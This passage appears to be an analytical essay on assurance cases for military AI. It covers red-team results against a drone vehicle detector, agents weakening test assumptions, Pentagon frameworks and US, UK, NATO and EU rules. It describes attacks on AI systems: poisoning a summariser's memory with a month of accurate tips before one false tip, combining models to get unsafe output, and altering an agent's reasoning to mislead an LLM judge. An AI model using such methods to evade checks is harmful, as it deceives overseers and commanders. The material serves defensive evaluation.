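The claim might be that when twenty vehicles cross open ground in the valley by day, without fog or smoke, headquarters will follow up at least six of them on average. It would assume an opponent who spends up to $20,000 per mission and has no copy of the detector.

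The first half of the claim sets the operating envelope, which excludes the tree line and smoke. The tree line is excluded because branches there hide many vehicles from both sensors. Smoke is excluded because staff can see a smoke screen and treat the ground behind it as unsearched. The second half of the claim comes from the threat model. Like the threat model, the claim is stated in terms of follow-ups instead of detections.

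The opponent can still park under the trees, so the case also needs a claim that headquarters' map will mark any ground outside the envelope as "not searched". The team can test this with ordinary staff, without flying the drone.

For the main claim, the red team flies 40 missions with each method. Headquarters uses seven of its ten follow-ups on detections that both sensors made and three on detections that only one made.

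| Opponent's method | Cost per mission | Real vehicles followed up, on average | Within the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 | Yes |
| Optimised pattern, with the design cost spread over 1,000 vehicles | $11,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Cold decoys | $20,000 | 7.7 | Yes |
| Jamming | $15,000 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Heated decoys and thermal covers | $45,000 | 2.3 | No, over budget |

The case should rest on the most damaging method within the budget. Let $F(a)$ be the average number of vehicles followed up under attack $a$, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of attacks the team tested within the budget, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks the opponent could afford. Then

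$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{T}} F(a) = 7.0 \;\ge\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} F(a)$$

The tests measure the left-hand side, while the claim is that the right-hand side is at least six. The 95% lower bound for jamming after 40 missions is about 6.3, so the argument must include a reason why the best untested attack would spare at most about 0.3 more vehicles than jamming does.

The team could give several reasons. The red team included people who had hidden vehicles for a living, it could choose any method within the budget, and it found nothing worse in its last two rounds of attack. The test range has soil and vegetation like the valley's, and the drone flew at a similar height above the ground. The fleet runs the same detector file that was tested, and ordinary staff chose the follow-ups. A reviewer can challenge each reason separately. For example, if the tests took place in June and the drone will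 fly in January, the reviewer can ask for test missions over snow.

The strongest objection to this case is that it depends on the price of the opponent's countermeasures. Heated decoys and thermal covers bring the average down to 2.3, and the claim holds only because they cost $45,000. If the opponent finds cheaper heaters and the cost falls to $20,000, the claim becomes false even if the drone hasn't changed. Headquarters could respond by choosing follow-ups at random, but that would raise the average only to 4.8. The developers have no complete answer, so they should say so in the case and name the officer who accepts the risk.

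The claim should lapse if a drone is lost over enemy territory, a heated decoy is discovered, the monitoring of missed vehicles raises an alarm, or a new detector or follow-up rule is introduced. Otherwise, it should expire after six months. The drone can keep flying after the claim has ended, but the commander should then treat its reports of empty roads as unconfirmed.

### What agents do to the argument

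The drone's assurance case is manageable because its detector stays the same between updates. Richard and colleagues examined whether testers can make a similar argument for agents in military headquarters. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relies on. There were eight in total, and agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table follow the paper's scenarios.

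| Assumption behind the tests | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two transfers of a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack without protection |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to query |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally joins with its own software and rules of engagement |
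| Repeated runs come from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so two staffs with the same problem get different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander |
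| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Supply, strike and surveillance plans are each sound but assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise | Recommendations arrive so quickly that approval becomes routine |

An opponent can exploit several of these weaknesses. Suppose the report summariser keeps a record of which informants have been reliable. An opponent could send it accurate but unimportant tips for a month, then one false tip that matters. Testing the tool with an empty memory would not show how much weight it gives the false tip after a month of accurate ones.

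Testing each part separately can also miss a serious weakness. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve military agents, so the figures may not apply to them, but it shows that components that are safe alone can form an unsafe system. Testing the whole system is difficult, however. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported improvements smaller than the normal variation between runs.

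Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. Four kinds of narrower claim can still be supported, as long as the methods behind them mature.

- **A bounded mission.** The agent is trusted for one role in stated conditions, such as proposing supply routes in one region. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar when they list the roads and weather a car can handle, but military conditions are harder to list because an opponent can change them.
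- **A sound path to the answer.** Testers check which sources the agent used, which tools it ran and in what order, because a good final answer can hide an unsafe step.
- **Rules that software enforces.** This is runtime verification with the power to block an action before it takes effect.
- **Known variation between runs.** Testers repeat the same task from the same starting memory and report the spread of results as well as the average.

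Variation matters more for agents than for detectors because small errors build up over an agent's steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$).

Checking the agent's path by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it. An opponent who can influence the agent's output may also be able to mislead the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false positives by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certification.

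The assurance case for the report summariser can claim that every report from a priority source appears on the page or in a list below it, because ordinary software can enforce this. A claim that the page gives the commander an accurate picture would be far too broad. The narrower claim doesn't guarantee a good summary, but it does mean that a planted instruction can't hide one of these reports completely.

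Some evidence can come only from use in the field, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that officials keep renewing. Where evidence is missing, they want the remaining uncertainty to have an owner and an expiry condition. One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, run some live missions through both it and the fielded version, and measure how far the fielded version has diverged.

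The paper infers the eight weaknesses from how agents and tests work, and includes no tests of its own. It also relies on public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The conclusion about memory still seems secure because it follows from the design. An agent that uses what it has stored can behave differently a month later. The size of that difference is still unknown, but comparing the agent with a frozen copy could help measure it.

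The paper leaves human supervision largely unassessed because the practices it reviewed did not include the necessary studies of operators. This is a large gap, since the Pentagon has promised human oversight of agents as well as rigorous testing. Without such studies, the promise of oversight rests on an operator being present, with no evidence that the operator can intervene in time.

### One argument for several offices

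*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more practical problem of several Pentagon offices reviewing the same system separately. Most of the team worked in the Pentagon's own AI office. In their example, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts while penetration testers look for familiar software flaws. Neither group checks whether a printed pattern could make the robot move dangerously, so both may approve it. Safety engineers also talk about hazards where cyber specialists talk about threats, and developers may have to repeat similar tests for each office.

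The framework uses this evidence to support one main claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. In the first of three phases, developers describe the system, including foreseeable misuse, divide the main claim into smaller ones, and agree on who will review and accept the evidence. They then test, repair and retest the system until the responsible people accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it regularly, after major changes, and when they find signs of an unanticipated risk.

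Kapusta and colleagues call for rigorous red-teaming and assess an opponent alongside other external causes of risk. They also broaden MIL-STD-882's definition of a mishap, which covers unintentional death, injury and damage, to include harm to the mission. An ambush that succeeds because the drone missed the vehicles would then count. But they keep the standard's definition of risk as a combination of severity and probability, which works badly for the landing lights. For a deliberate attack, it would be better to record what the opponent has to know and spend. The team can estimate those, and they change less from day to day than the opponent's intentions.

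Richard's team and Kapusta's both want assurance cases, but they differ in how much they expect the main claim to cover. Richard and colleagues find broad claims, such as a promise about a system's whole life, unsupported for agents. Kapusta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting the claim to a defined scope and dividing it up. However, their framework prescribes no test methods and no acceptable level of risk, so a team could follow every step and still make weak claims. The four narrower kinds of claim would supply much of what is missing.

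The two papers also imply different retesting schedules. Under Kapusta's framework, only regular reassessment or monitoring would catch the growth of an agent's memory, because nobody would announce it as a "major change". A year between reassessments would be much too long for the summariser.

Kapusta and colleagues expect clearer requirements to speed up fielding, but they report no trial in which a programme used the framework and finished sooner. They acknowledge that the framework needs more detail before programmes can apply it.

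### What the US defence acts require

Congress sets much of US defence policy through a yearly authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections deal directly with how the Pentagon secures and assesses AI. The terms in the table come from AGORA's copies of those sections: *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

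| Section | Main duty | What it says about opponents | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for all the Pentagon's AI | Names tampering, theft of models, prompt injection, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks, among others | Policy by 16 June 2026, report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework that contractors must follow | Names data poisoning, insiders, tampering and theft, with the strictest rules for the most capable systems | No date for the framework, progress update by 16 June 2026 |
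| 1533 | A standard way to assess AI models | Requires test procedures and security requirements but does not mention opponents | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |

No public source appears to confirm whether the Pentagon met any of the 2026 deadlines. Three weeks before the August date, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still owed. Such reports go to congressional committees and may never become public.

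None of the three sections mentions evasion. The lists in sections 1512 and 1513 are open-ended, so the Pentagon could add it, but they now mostly cover interference with the model, its data or its text input. A contractor could fully protect the drone's detector against theft and tampering and still deliver one that misses every vehicle under a net.

Test procedures under Section 1533 could fill this gap, though perhaps not for the drone. The duty to assess "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. A fleet of 200 drones with two operators each has 400 users, so it may reach the threshold only if staff who read the drones' reports also count. A summariser on the Pentagon's AI portal would easily have enough users.

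Section 1513 has the most force because it applies to contractors through their contracts. It also instructs the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the framework is to become part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules and its cyber certification programme for contractors. But in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that programme, due to start in November, according to the Washington Examiner. The framework would then have to build on a programme with an uncertain timetable.

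Another provision, section 1507, protects some of the people who produce the evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, it stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing without first giving Congress a certification.

Congress was still negotiating the final text of the act for 2027 on 28 November 2026 (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee contained a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. If both provisions survive, a reported incident could end a claim's validity, and rapid deployment would leave less time to renew the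 claim.

### British, NATO, aviation and EU rules

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in November 2024, sets out how defence teams should put the ministry's AI principles into practice. One principle is that systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. This includes resistance to an opponent, but the principle doesn't specify how capable an opponent. The ministry has long required safety cases for its equipment, so British defence teams are used to making the kind of argument this principle requires.

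NATO's 2021 AI strategy warned that opponents would try to exploit flaws in the alliance's AI, and committed members to principles including reliability and traceability. NATO began work on a certification standard in 2023, and its revised 2024 strategy called for an alliance-wide approach to testing, but members still approve their own weapons. A common format for assurance cases would help when one country's agent has to rely on another's, because each country could see which opponent the other had tested against.

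In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a process for certifying machine learning. It mainly covers models that developers train and then freeze, like the drone's detector. The draft gives data and operating conditions much of the role that detailed code requirements play in DO-178C, which handles incomplete requirements better than any older standard does. But aviation covers deliberate attacks in separate security standards, such as DO-326A, so a safety team and a security team could each assume the other is handling the painted roof.

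The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply if a company also sells the same product for civil use, or if the police later use an army's system. Software that recognises people, for example, may count as high-risk when border police use it. High-risk systems must withstand attempts to alter their output, including through poisoned data and inputs designed to cause errors.

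The civil law is therefore more explicit about evasion than the three US defence provisions. A dual-use product may reach an army with some evidence about hostile input that the law would not require from a purely military product. That evidence is worth requesting, but the buyer has to check the threat model behind it, because resisting smugglers is only weak evidence that a product can resist an army with a captured copy. The exclusion also gives companies a reason to create a separate military version and skip the civil paperwork. An army can prevent this by demanding the same evidence in its contract.

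### Checklists or argued cases

DO-178C and the cyber authorisation process work largely as checklists. Checklists are useful because a buyer can compare two products against the same list, and an official who knows little about machine learning can see whether an item is missing. They are also easier to enforce. For example, if a contract requires signed model files, a court can decide whether the supplier delivered them.

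A fixed list works less well when the opponent can read it too. If every detector has to pass tests with the same ten disguises, crews will use one that isn't on the list. The list also can't show which items matter for a particular mission, and it has no place to record that the drone's protection depends on the price of heaters.

An argued case can include that admission, but the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that writing the case had become a paperwork exercise. No opponent was involved, and a careful case should have caught the hazard. An argued case can therefore become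 little more than a checklist, and its prose makes this harder to notice because it looks thoughtful.

Someone outside the project should write the strongest objection to the assurance case, with enough access and time to do it well. That costs money and needs reviewers who understand both the system and the opponent, but the Pentagon's operational test office has lost about half its staff. If there are too few reviewers to read a long argument, enforcing a short checklist will do more good.

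Argued cases are also hard to compare if each supplier chooses its own opponent. One company might claim that headquarters will follow up nine vehicles against an opponent with $5,000, and another that it will follow up seven against an opponent with $20,000. The first figure may be higher only because the test was easier. The buyer should therefore write the threat model, and every case should state the opponent's budget and knowledge, the number of independent trials, the worst result, and the date or event that ends the claim.

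A checklist suits measures that work the same way in every system, such as signed files, separate test data, logs and limits on an agent's permissions. The assurance case can then focus on whether the system will do its job against a particular opponent. A contract can make that part enforceable too, for instance by letting the buyer withhold some of the payment if an independent red team with a budget of $20,000 per mission brings the average below six vehicles. Suppliers would probably respond by making more modest claims, which would be useful to the commander before a flight.
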